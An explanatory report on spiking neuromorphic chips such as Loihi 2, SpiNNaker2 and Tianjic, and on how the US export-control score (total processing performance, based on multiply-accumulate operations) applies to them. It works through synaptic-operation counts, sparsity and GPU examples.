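# Spiking neuromorphic processors and chip thresholds based on multiply-accumulate operations

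## What is a spiking processor, and why do governments measure chips?

A spiking processor is a computer chip whose units exchange short event messages, called spikes, and compute mainly when one arrives. The design loosely imitates how nerve cells signal to one another, and engineers also call it a neuromorphic chip. Examples include Intel's Loihi 2, the European SpiNNaker2 and the Chinese Tianjic. Most of these chips are research devices, but researchers have built some large machines from them. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe Hala Point, which joins 1,152 Loihi 2 processors, and Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system that has more than two billion artificial neurons on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts.

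Most commercial AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. US export rules score AI chips by how fast they can do that multiplication. Spiking processors work differently enough that it is unclear what score they should get, or how informative that score would be.

### Ordinary neural networks

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and no bias, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If the first weight were 0.1 instead, the sum would be −0.2 and the neuron would output zero. Multiplying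 two numbers and adding the result to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which engineers count by convention as two operations.

Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. In the simplest arrangement, every neuron in a layer receives the same inputs. The layer's weights then form a matrix with one row per neuron, and computing the layer means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights and needs one MAC per weight, but it applies the activation function only 4,096 times.

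Large language models have the same imbalance. Nearly all of them use the transformer design, a stack of layers that each combine an attention step (which relates the words of a text to one another) with a feed-forward network of the kind just described. The computation needed for the activation and normalisation steps grows in proportion to the model's width, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), while the computation needed to multiply by a square weight matrix grows with the square of the width. Measured running time is less lopsided than the operation count because moving data also takes time. *Compression Trinity* (2026) puts the weight-matrix layers at about 52% of training time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 GPU. *Empowering Vector Architectures for ML* (2025) cites a figure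 of over 80% for the share of running time that large language models spend on all matrix multiplication.

The weights and biases are the model's parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and Patel and Singh note reports of a trillion or more for the largest current systems, whose developers do not publish the number. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference means using the trained model, with the weights held fixed.

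The number of operations in both is easy to estimate. In inference, each weight takes part in roughly one MAC, or two operations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. In training, each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications per step, one to compute the output and two to trace the error back, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took around 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, almost all of them in MACs.

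### A neuron that keeps a running total

Spiking networks replace this neuron with one that has a memory. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores a number called the membrane potential. Incoming spikes raise or lower the potential, and between spikes it decays towards its resting value. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the potential drops.

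The original model is a differential equation borrowed from an electrical circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Digital chips usually work in time steps instead. In the version that Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, derive, each step comes down to three lines:

h(t) = β × u(t − 1) + (sum of the weights of all inputs that spiked at step t)

s(t) = 1 if h(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

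u(t) = h(t) − θ × s(t)

Here u is the potential remaining at the end of a step, h is the potential after the new input, θ is the threshold and s indicates whether the neuron fired. The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets the leak and equals exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of a time step and τ is the time constant of the decay, so more potential leaks away during a longer step. The weights are learnable, as in an ordinary network.

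Suppose a neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The threshold is 1, β is 0.5 and the potential starts at zero.

| Time step | Inputs that spike | Left over after the leak | Weights added | Potential h | Output | Potential after reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | spike | 0.4 |
| 3 | A and C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | spike | 0.1 |

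Input A spikes at every step, but A alone is too weak to make the neuron fire at step 1. At step 3, the new input adds up to only 0.9, but the neuron crosses the threshold because 0.2 remained from before. This spike also depends on the reset rule. *AR-LIF* (2025) distinguishes the soft reset used here, which subtracts a fixed amount, from a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero. Under a hard reset, the potential at step 3 would have been 0.9 and the neuron would not have fired. Two chips that both run "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons can therefore give different outputs from the same weights.

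In the example, the spiking neuron added a weight five times, once for each incoming spike. It didn't have to multiply at the inputs, because a spike is either there or not. An ordinary neuron with three inputs, evaluated three times, would have done nine MACs. But the spiking neuron also had to apply the leak and check the threshold at every step, and store its potential from one step to the next.

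### Computing only when an event arrives

Event-driven execution extends the same saving to a whole layer. Yousefzadeh (2025), in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*, explains it with SENECA, a research chip made of many small processor cores joined by an on-chip network. When a neuron fires, its core sends a packet that identifies the neuron, because thousands of neurons share the same wires and a bare electrical pulse would not show which one fired. The network carries the packet to the cores that hold the next layer. Each of those cores looks up the weights that connect the source neuron to its own neurons and adds them to the stored potentials. A core with no packets to process sits idle.

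Within one time step, adding only the weights of the inputs that spike gives the same sums as the full matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix by a list of inputs means scaling each column by one input and adding up the columns, so a column scaled by zero contributes nothing. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons and 50 of the inputs spike, the chip performs 50,000 additions instead of the million MACs the full multiplication needs.

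How much this saves depends on how many neurons spike at each step. According to Yousefzadeh, 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. If every input spiked at every step, there would be no zeros to skip, and the chip would still have to handle all the packets. Overhead also reduces the savings when each spike reaches only a few neurons. On SENECA, preparing to process such a spike can take longer than processing it. A spiking network may also need many time steps to do what an ordinary network does in one pass.

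Many newer chips also allow graded spikes, which carry a multi-bit number. The receiving core must multiply that number by the weight before adding it, a step that ordinary spikes avoid. Yousefzadeh describes graded spikes as controversial because they are not directly biologically plausible, but they can raise accuracy or reduce the number of spikes a network needs. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 both support them.

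### Memory beside the arithmetic

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) instead defines neuromorphic computing by the chip storing its synaptic data in or next to the circuits that use it. This reduces the energy spent moving data. Patel and Singh put the energy of one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu point out in *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) that even on the chip, fetching an 8-bit weight from memory outside the core often takes more than ten times the energy of a MAC. Spiking processors therefore split their memory into small blocks and give each core its own.

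This arrangement uses a lot of silicon. One arithmetic unit can serve hundreds of neurons in turn, but every neuron needs permanent storage for its potential and its weights. Yousefzadeh and colleagues found that memory fills more than 80% of the area of recent chips, and that networks often leave most of it unused because their layers do not fit the fixed size of the cores. They cite a small image-recognition network whose 36 megabits of parameters took up 4 gigabits of memory across 16 first-generation Loihi chips, an efficiency below 1%. Larger memory blocks waste less area, but each access uses more energy. In the 22-nanometre process the researchers measured, the energy per bit rose from about 5 to about 80 femtojoules as blocks grew from a kilobit to a megabit.

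A processor that handles spikes one at a time also reads and rewrites the same potentials repeatedly. SENECA's developers reduced this by processing four spikes together, so that each potential needed only one read and one write for the group. That halved both energy use and running time. GPUs use the same method on a much larger scale.

### How a GPU differs

A GPU has groups of arithmetic units that run the same instruction at the same time on different data, and dedicated circuits for multiplying blocks of a matrix. In ordinary dense operation, it multiplies every input by every weight, including zeros. Skipping zeros wherever they fall would disrupt the regular flow of data that makes the hardware fast. Recent GPUs can exploit zeros in a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four weights, but Patel and Singh note that these GPUs handle irregular zeros poorly.

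The lockstep design is most efficient when the chip can reuse each weight many times after loading it. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it needs roughly 295 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. Training and reading a long prompt allow that much reuse, but generating text for a single user uses each two-byte weight for only one MAC per token. A MAC counts as two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte and can reach only about a third of one percent of its peak rate. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users at once. Even on the chips that export rules were written around, some important workloads therefore run far below the peak rate.

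### Why export rules use a number

Export officials cannot watch what a buyer will do with a chip, so they need a test to apply before it ships. The United States began controlling advanced AI chips in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which cited China's use of technology to modernise its military. When the agency revised the controls a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. A peak arithmetic rate suits this purpose because it gives some indication of how fast a chip could train a large model, and because designers and manufacturers can calculate it from the design. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) stressed the need to give chip fabricators "objective, bright-line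 rules". Rates can also be added across chips, which matters because officials may have worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater quantities of weaker chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The latest rule, from November 2026, applies the official score, total processing performance (TPP), to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP of computing power provided to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Any such score assumes a unit of work, and TPP assumes the multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). This is reasonable for GPUs running transformers, because nearly all of that work consists of MACs. A spiking processor may work mainly by adding weights when spikes arrive, and its makers usually report synaptic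 operations per second, which counts the operations at connections that a spike has reached.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the US number fits spiking chips at all, including which of their operations count as MACs and what scores result. The second is whether someone could build a machine from such chips that matched a large AI model while scoring low. Patel and Singh conclude that no current neuromorphic chip can run one of the largest language models, so evidence on the second question has to come from smaller spiking models and what limits their growth.

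## What does the US export threshold count?

The US score for AI chips comes from entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods whose export may need a licence. Officials wrote the entry in October 2022, replaced its core a year later and have amended it several times since. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reprints it in full. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a deadline in one of the notes. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed a worldwide licence requirement that the agency had never enforced, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exports need a licence.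 Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes includes none to the scoring formula or the single-chip thresholds.

### The formula

The entry defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and the entry spells out the operation as D = A × B + C. Because datasheets also count each MAC as two operations, 2 × MacTOPS is, for most AI chips, the "TOPS" or "FLOPS" figure that the maker already prints.

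The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies an 8-bit weight by a 4-bit activation and adds the product to a 32-bit running total, the bit length is 8. In the 2022 version, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the highest bit length of any input or output. On a strict reading, that would have made the bit length in this example 32 and quadrupled the score. Weighting by bit length puts chips of different precision on one scale. In the entry's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip supports several precisions, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score.

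A chip with 100 small cores that can each perform 50 billion 8-bit MACs per second has a TPP of 80, because each core contributes 2 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.8. TPP does not depend on whether software can keep all the cores busy or whether the memory can supply them with data. An H100 that is nearly idle while generating text for a single user has the same TPP as one that is training a model.

### The thresholds, with GPUs as examples

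Entry 3A090 has an upper tier, paragraph a, and a lower tier, paragraph b. Both tiers use TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the criteria in any one of that tier's rows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
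| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor in most AI accelerators.

The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion MACs, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. The die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.5. The H100's TPP is more than three times the a.1 threshold, and the chip would also meet a.2.

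The next table applies the same arithmetic to other GPUs, using published or widely reported figures for dense 16-bit computation. It omits performance density for GPUs whose TPP alone determines whether they meet the threshold and whose dies are more complicated.

| GPU | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
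| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | – | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | – | 8,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and it falls just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 in b.1, and its density is just under the 3.2 in b.2. But it reads from memory faster than an H100, which makes it well suited to generating text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China despite these scores.

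### Why officials added performance density

The 2022 entry had no density test. A chip needed a licence only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary working memory. The second condition limited the rule to chips designed to work together in large groups, but it was easy to avoid. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its arithmetic performance the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

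In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old paragraphs with the present tiers. It dropped the link-speed condition, so the A800's TPP of 4,992 was now enough by itself to bring the chip under control. A limit on TPP alone would still have let buyers train large models on larger numbers of weaker chips, as CSET described. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many. The performance density thresholds prevent most of this, because cutting up a chip divides its performance and area equally. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.5 and would fall under a.2.

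A density of 5.92 is close to that of a chip that just reaches the main threshold on the largest practical die. At that density, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would measure 811 square millimetres, and chipmaking machines can print a single die of up to about 858. The density test therefore covers smaller chips with about the same performance per square millimetre as an A100. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would have to be larger than 270 square millimetres to fall outside a.2, and larger than 500 to fall outside b.2 too.

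Neither tier applies to a chip with a TPP below 1,600, whatever its density. If the designer cut the H100 into ten pieces instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,584 and need no licence under this entry. Communication between the ten chips would take energy and time, and the designer would have to keep them in separate packages, since the formula adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit. This lower limit matters for spiking processors because their designers already build large machines out of many small chips.

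### The spiking units that dropped out of the text

The 2022 version covered both ordinary processors that execute instructions and what it called primitive computational units. Its examples of these units included artificial neurons, MAC units, processing units that use memristors (circuit elements whose resistance stores a value) and "spiking units". An exporter had to count 2N − 1 operations whenever such a unit updated an output from N inputs, the same number as in an ordinary weighted sum, which takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. A neuron with 1,000 inputs therefore counted as 1,999 operations per update.

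The wording also treated each modifiable weight as an input, so on a literal reading the neuron had 2,000 inputs and performed 3,999 operations. It included no instruction on how to treat inputs that stayed silent. For analogue units, which have no bit length in the usual sense, the exporter multiplied the operation rate by eight.

Companies complained that the rule was too complex. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand it, but agreed to simplify the calculations in 3A090 and worked on the new parameters with its technical advisory committees. The revised rule uses a single formula for every chip, based on one operation that GPUs perform constantly. It no longer mentions spiking units or how to count their operations.

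### What is left for a spiking chip to be scored on

The present tiers apply to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". The entry does not define this phrase or put it in the quotation marks that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, identify terms with a special meaning in the control list. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic all compute digitally, so they appear to qualify on any ordinary reading. Whether analogue chips qualify is less clear. A chip with one digital core meets the opening words, and the formula then adds up "all processing units", without the word "digital". A regulator could argue that this includes the analogue units on a mixed chip, although the text no longer explains how to give them a bit length.

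A note to the entry lists the kinds of chip it can cover, including GPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors and application-specific integrated circuits. Many spiking processors fit at least one of these descriptions, so their makers can't argue that they are exempt because they aren't GPUs. But a chip still has to reach the thresholds, and one that performs no MACs has no obvious MacTOPS figure. The figure is easier to determine for graded spikes, because processing each one takes a multiplication and an addition, D = A × B + C. The bit length is then that of the spike's number or the weight, whichever is wider.

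If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the exporter must use the dense value. This lowers the score of a GPU such as Nvidia's H100 from the advertised figure of almost 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which applies to sparse matrices with a particular fixed pattern of zeros, to 990 trillion. The rule seems intended to exclude a marketing figure that few users achieve.

For an event-driven chip, the same clause could leave a real difference in useful work uncounted. For example, a spiking chip might be able to perform 10 trillion 8-bit MACs per second and run a network in which 95% of the inputs are zero. If it skips every zero with no overhead, it runs the network as fast as an ordinary chip that performs 200 trillion MACs per second. Engineers would call 200 trillion the spiking chip's dense-equivalent rate. The spiking chip's TPP is 2 × 10 × 8 = 160, while the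 ordinary chip's is 3,200. No real chip skips zeros without overhead, but the formula would give the spiking chip the same 160 however many zeros there were.

The exporter must calculate MacTOPS at its theoretical maximum, which the entry presumes is the highest value the maker claims in a manual or brochure. (The 2025 printing has "annual", evidently a misprint for "manual".) The presumption suits GPUs because their makers compete on this number. Makers of spiking chips usually advertise synaptic operations per second, which the entry does not mention. An exporter would then have to work out a peak MAC rate from the circuit design and clock speed, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which circuits to include. SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic can also run ordinary neural networks, so their exporters can at least start from a conventional MAC rate.

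Neither tier applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker does not design or market for data centres. This excludes gaming hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a graphics card for Chinese gamers, whose TPP of about 4,700 and density of about 7.7 would otherwise put it in the upper tier. A spiking chip below that TPP limit for cameras, drones or hearing aids would also be excluded, whatever its density, but one that its maker sells in racks for large simulations would not. Since the test depends on design and marketing, the exclusion could cover the same silicon in one product but not in another.

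**Die area.** Performance density counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, current flows through a raised fin or a stack of thin sheets instead of along the flat surface. Most foundries adopted them at about the 16- or 14-nanometre generation. A designer therefore can't lower the density of an advanced chip by packaging it with a large, cheap die from an older process.

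Several spiking chips, including SpiNNaker2 at 22 nanometres and Tianjic at 28, are made entirely on older processes. Their applicable area is zero, so their performance density is undefined, and the entry has no rule for this case. The sensible reading is that the density tests cannot apply, so these chips are covered only if their TPP reaches 4,800. One could instead treat their density as infinite, since density grows without limit as the area shrinks, but that would treat old technology more harshly than new, against the evident purpose of the test.

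Loihi 2 uses non-planar transistors. But the definition includes the whole logic die, not only the arithmetic circuits, so a chip that is mostly memory, as recent spiking chips are, tends to have a low performance density even in the most modern process.

A further note requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier unless they can show otherwise, partly by counting transistors. The presumption does not use TPP to identify these chips, and is one possible model for regulating spiking hardware.

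### Two rules from 2026 that reuse the score

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, changed how officials review licence applications but left 3A090 unchanged. Officials previously presumed they would refuse applications to export listed chips to China or Macau. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM (the main working memory outside the processor) bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is only slightly below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

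An exporter must meet several conditions to get this treatment:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay orders from American customers.
- The TPP shipped to China and Macau comes to no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- The recipient screens remote users and has adequate physical security.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment and confirms the specifications, including TPP.

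The presumption of refusal remains for chips re-exported from a third country, and for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

Memory bandwidth adds information that TPP lacks. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads from memory about 43% faster, and memory speed matters more than peak arithmetic speed when generating text for a few users. The bandwidth limit covers only traffic to and from DRAM chips. A processor that keeps its weights in on-die memory, as most spiking processors do, could therefore have a measured bandwidth close to zero while moving data internally at a very high rate.

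The other rule is the November 2026 control on data centres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 officials had not treated renting out computing power as an export. The new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, facilities that share work over a network count as one. But the licence requirement applies to chips that 3A090 already covers, and to related items such as computers that contain them. A data centre built entirely from chips below the 3A090 thresholds would not need a licence under this rule, however large it was.

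### The 8 TOPS entry

Chips that don't meet the 3A090 threshold may still come under entry 3A991.p, which has a much lower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this entry in October 2022 for chips with a processing performance of 8 TOPS or more, or with links to other chips that carry at least 150 gigabytes per second. These chips are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which require a licence for a few destinations. The 2023 rule that rewrote 3A090 also made a conforming change to 3A991.p.

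Eight trillion operations per second is very little for an AI chip, and the processors in many phones exceed it. At 8 bits it corresponds to a TPP of 64, which is one twenty-fifth of the lowest TPP threshold in 3A090.

The 2022 text of 3A991.p also differs from TPP in that it neither weights operations by bit length nor requires them to be multiply-accumulates. Its technical note covers integer, floating-point, fixed-point and bitwise operations, measured at the rate the chip could reach with all its processing elements running at once. An integer addition therefore counts as an operation, so a spiking chip that could add 8 trillion weights per second to its neurons' potentials would meet the threshold without multiplying anything. Those additions would count toward TPP only if an official treated each one as a multiply-accumulate.

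## Why does a synaptic operation not convert into a multiply-accumulate?

Whether a spiking chip has a TPP at all depends on what the chip does when a spike reaches a connection. Engineers call this work a synaptic operation. Suppose a spike reaches a core that holds 1,000 neurons connected to the neuron that fired. For each connection, the core reads the weight and the receiving neuron's potential, adds them, and writes the sum back as the new potential. The core has then performed 1,000 synaptic operations to handle the one packet that carried the spike, and it hasn't yet checked whether any of the receiving neurons should fire.

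A MAC in an ordinary layer takes slightly more work than a synaptic operation. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) cites an estimate that each MAC takes three memory reads and one write, while each addition of a weight takes two reads and one write. The extra read is presumably for the input value, which a chip with binary spikes doesn't need to look up because a packet arrives only when the value is one.

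A synaptic operation involves an addition but no multiplication when spikes are binary, and a complete MAC when they are graded. Two chips advertised at a billion synaptic operations per second could therefore be doing different arithmetic. A synaptic operation also normally counts as one operation, while a MAC counts as two on a GPU datasheet.

Researchers usually count a network's synaptic operations from its spikes. *SPEAR* (2025), which presents a method for pruning spiking networks, multiplies the number of spikes each neuron fires by its number of outgoing connections and adds up the results. A neuron that fires three times and has 1,000 connections contributes 3,000 operations. The total varies with the input, so *SPEAR* averages it over a dataset, which gives a figure for a network running on particular data, whereas TPP describes a chip.

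### What NeuroBench counts

Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroBench*, proposed a common set of measurements for spiking and ordinary networks. Their benchmark divides synaptic operations into three figures, each for one pass through the network:

- **Dense operations** cover every connection, including those where the input or the weight is zero. Hardware that cannot skip zeros has to do all of this work.
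- **Effective MACs** cover only connections where the input and the weight are both non-zero, and where the input can be something other than zero or one.
- **Effective accumulates (ACs)** cover the remaining non-zero connections, where the input is binary.

*SPEAR*'s formula, by comparison, does not exclude zero-weight connections or separate additions from MACs. The table gives some of Yik and colleagues' published results.

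| Task and network | Passes per second | Dense operations per pass | Effective MACs | Effective ACs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken keywords, ordinary | 1 | 25.9 million | 7.85 million | 0 |
| Spoken keywords, spiking | 200 | 3.39 million | 0 | 365,000 |
| Road users on camera, ordinary | 20 | 284 billion | 248 billion | 0 |
| Road users on camera, part spiking | 20 | 98.5 billion | 37.6 billion | 560 million |
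| Finger movement, ordinary | 250 | 4,704 | 3,836 | 0 |
| Finger movement, spiking | 250 | 4,900 | 0 | 276 |

The finger-movement networks use recordings of a monkey's brain to predict how its fingertip moves. They are the easiest pair to compare because both run 250 times per second and predict equally well. The spiking network needs 276 additions per pass, and the ordinary one needs 3,836 MACs, about 14 times as many.

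The networks for detecting road users show why the benchmark separates MACs from ACs. In the partly spiking network, ACs make up only about 1.5% of the effective operations. A single total of 38 billion synaptic operations would not show that nearly all of them include a multiplication. This network was also less accurate than the ordinary one, scoring 0.271 against 0.429 on a standard measure of detection quality.

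The ordinary camera network also shows that the number of zeros is a poor guide to how much work a chip can skip. About 63% of its neuron outputs were zero, but 87% of the dense operations remained, rather than the 37% that the zeros alone would suggest. Yik and colleagues found that normalisation layers had made many of the zeros nonzero before the next weights multiplied them. Neurons that often output zero also tended to have fewer outgoing connections, so skipping them saved fewer operations.

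### Converting the operations of one layer

If every input connects to every neuron in a layer, skipping the silent inputs reduces the work of one time step to the number of dense MACs times the firing rate. The chip repeats this at every step:

synaptic operations = dense MACs × firing rate × time steps

An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs 1,000,000 dense MACs. A spiking layer of the same size, run for four time steps at a firing rate of 10%, needs 400,000 synaptic operations, because 100 inputs spike at each step and each spike reaches 1,000 neurons. At a 40% firing rate it needs 1,600,000, which is more than the ordinary layer's MAC count even though most inputs are silent at each step.

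The average number of spikes each input sends is the firing rate multiplied by the number of time steps. A spiking layer performs fewer synaptic operations than a dense layer performs multiply-accumulates only if this average is below one. The break-even firing rate is therefore one divided by the number of time steps, which is 25% for four steps and 0.5% for 200.

That comparison assumes the ordinary chip multiplies every zero. If it can skip zeros too, the spiking layer must use fewer operations to break even. When half of the ordinary layer's inputs are zero, 500,000 MACs remain, and the break-even firing rate over four steps is 12.5%.

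The keyword networks in the table show the effect of many time steps. The spiking network divides one second of audio into 200 steps of 5 milliseconds. It performs 365,000 additions per step, far fewer than the ordinary network's 7.85 million effective MACs, but these add up to 73 million over the full second. That total is about nine times the ordinary network's effective MACs and almost three times its dense operations. The spiking network was also less accurate, at 93.5% against 97.1% on the words it had originally learned.

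The comparison reverses if the user wants a new answer every 5 milliseconds, as in a device that listens continuously. The spiking network still needs 73 million additions per second because it carries its potentials forward. An ordinary network that reprocessed the latest second of audio each time would need about 1.6 billion effective MACs per second, roughly 21 times as many, though a designer could reduce that number by reusing intermediate results. The number of MACs that one synaptic operation replaces therefore depends partly on how often the application needs an answer.

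Real networks also deviate from the formula because their neurons have different numbers of connections. In the spiking keyword network, 8.4% of neuron outputs were non-zero, so the formula would predict about 285,000 additions per pass, but the measured count was 365,000. The formula is exact only if the firing rate is an average weighted by each input's number of connections.

### Why sparsity over time steps is not activation sparsity

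Papers on spiking networks often report that 90% or more of the possible spikes never occur. This percentage is not directly comparable to the activation sparsity of an ordinary network, because the two have different denominators. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 values that could be zero, while a spiking layer of the same size has 4,000 possible spikes over four time steps. NeuroBench's activation-sparsity figure averages over all time steps, so it isn't directly comparable either.

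Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, worked out how far apart the two figures can be. They considered rate coding, in which the number of spikes represents a value. Over four steps, a neuron can represent 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 by firing zero to four times. A value of zero costs nothing, but any other value takes between one and four spikes. If γ is the activation sparsity of the ordinary network and T the number of time steps, then

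(1 − γ) / T ≤ firing rate ≤ 1 − γ

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 inputs in the example layer are zero, so that activation sparsity is 60%. The spiking version has to represent the other 400 values. The number of spikes depends on how large they are:

| The 400 non-zero values | Spikes | Firing rate | Synaptic operations | MACs after skipping zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ¼ | 400 | 10% | 400,000 | 400,000 |
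| Spread evenly from ¼ to 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| All 1 | 1,600 | 40% | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |

In the first row, 90% of the possible spikes are missing, yet the spiking chip performs as many operations as an ordinary chip that skips the 60% of inputs that are zero. The spiking chip can never perform fewer with this code, because each non-zero input takes at least one synaptic operation per connection on the spiking chip and one MAC per connection on the ordinary chip, while a zero takes none on either. Codes that use fewer spikes still have to send something for each non-zero value, unless the absence of a spike can represent a non-zero value.

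The choice of denominator also affects published savings. *TONUS* (2025) describes a network for estimating human poses, with a spiking part designed for Loihi 2 and an ordinary part for a GPU. It counts ACs in the first part and MACs in the second, and reports an average sparsity factor of 26 compared with an equivalent dense network. The meaning of such a factor depends on whether the dense network runs once or at every time step. At 10% firing over four steps, the example layer has a factor of 2.5 if the dense network runs once and 10 if it runs at every step.

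### Peak rates and measured rates

A maker can measure how many synaptic operations a chip performs each second on a real task, or calculate how many it could perform if every adder were busy. Only the calculated figure resembles TPP, which is also a theoretical maximum. An imaginary chip with 100 cores, each able to add eight weights per clock cycle at 200 megahertz, would have a peak of 160 billion synaptic operations per second.

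If the chip runs the example layer for 1,000 time steps per second, to keep pace with a sensor, it performs 100 million synaptic operations per second at a firing rate of 10% and 10 million at 1%. The measured operation rate falls as the network becomes sparser, so a better network can make the chip look slower. An exporter who entered the measured rate in the TPP formula would get a score thousands of times lower than the peak rate would give.

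Even the peak rate of synaptic operations has no fixed conversion to MACs. With 10% firing over four steps, the imaginary chip needs an average of only 0.4 synaptic operations to replace each dense MAC, so its peak rate is equivalent to 400 billion dense MACs per second. At 40% firing, the same hardware's peak rate is equivalent to only 100 billion.

### Work outside the count

Synaptic operations do not include the updates that each neuron needs at every time step: the leak, the threshold check and any reset. Yik and colleagues left these updates out of their count because the resources each update requires depend on the neuron model and the circuit. According to *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, NeuroBench's software counts potential updates separately.

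The updates are a small part of the work in the example layer, where 1,000 neurons over four steps need 4,000 updates and 400,000 synaptic operations. They are a larger share when neurons have few inputs. A neuron with nine inputs that each fire in 10% of steps receives about 0.9 spikes per step, so it needs slightly more updates than synaptic operations.

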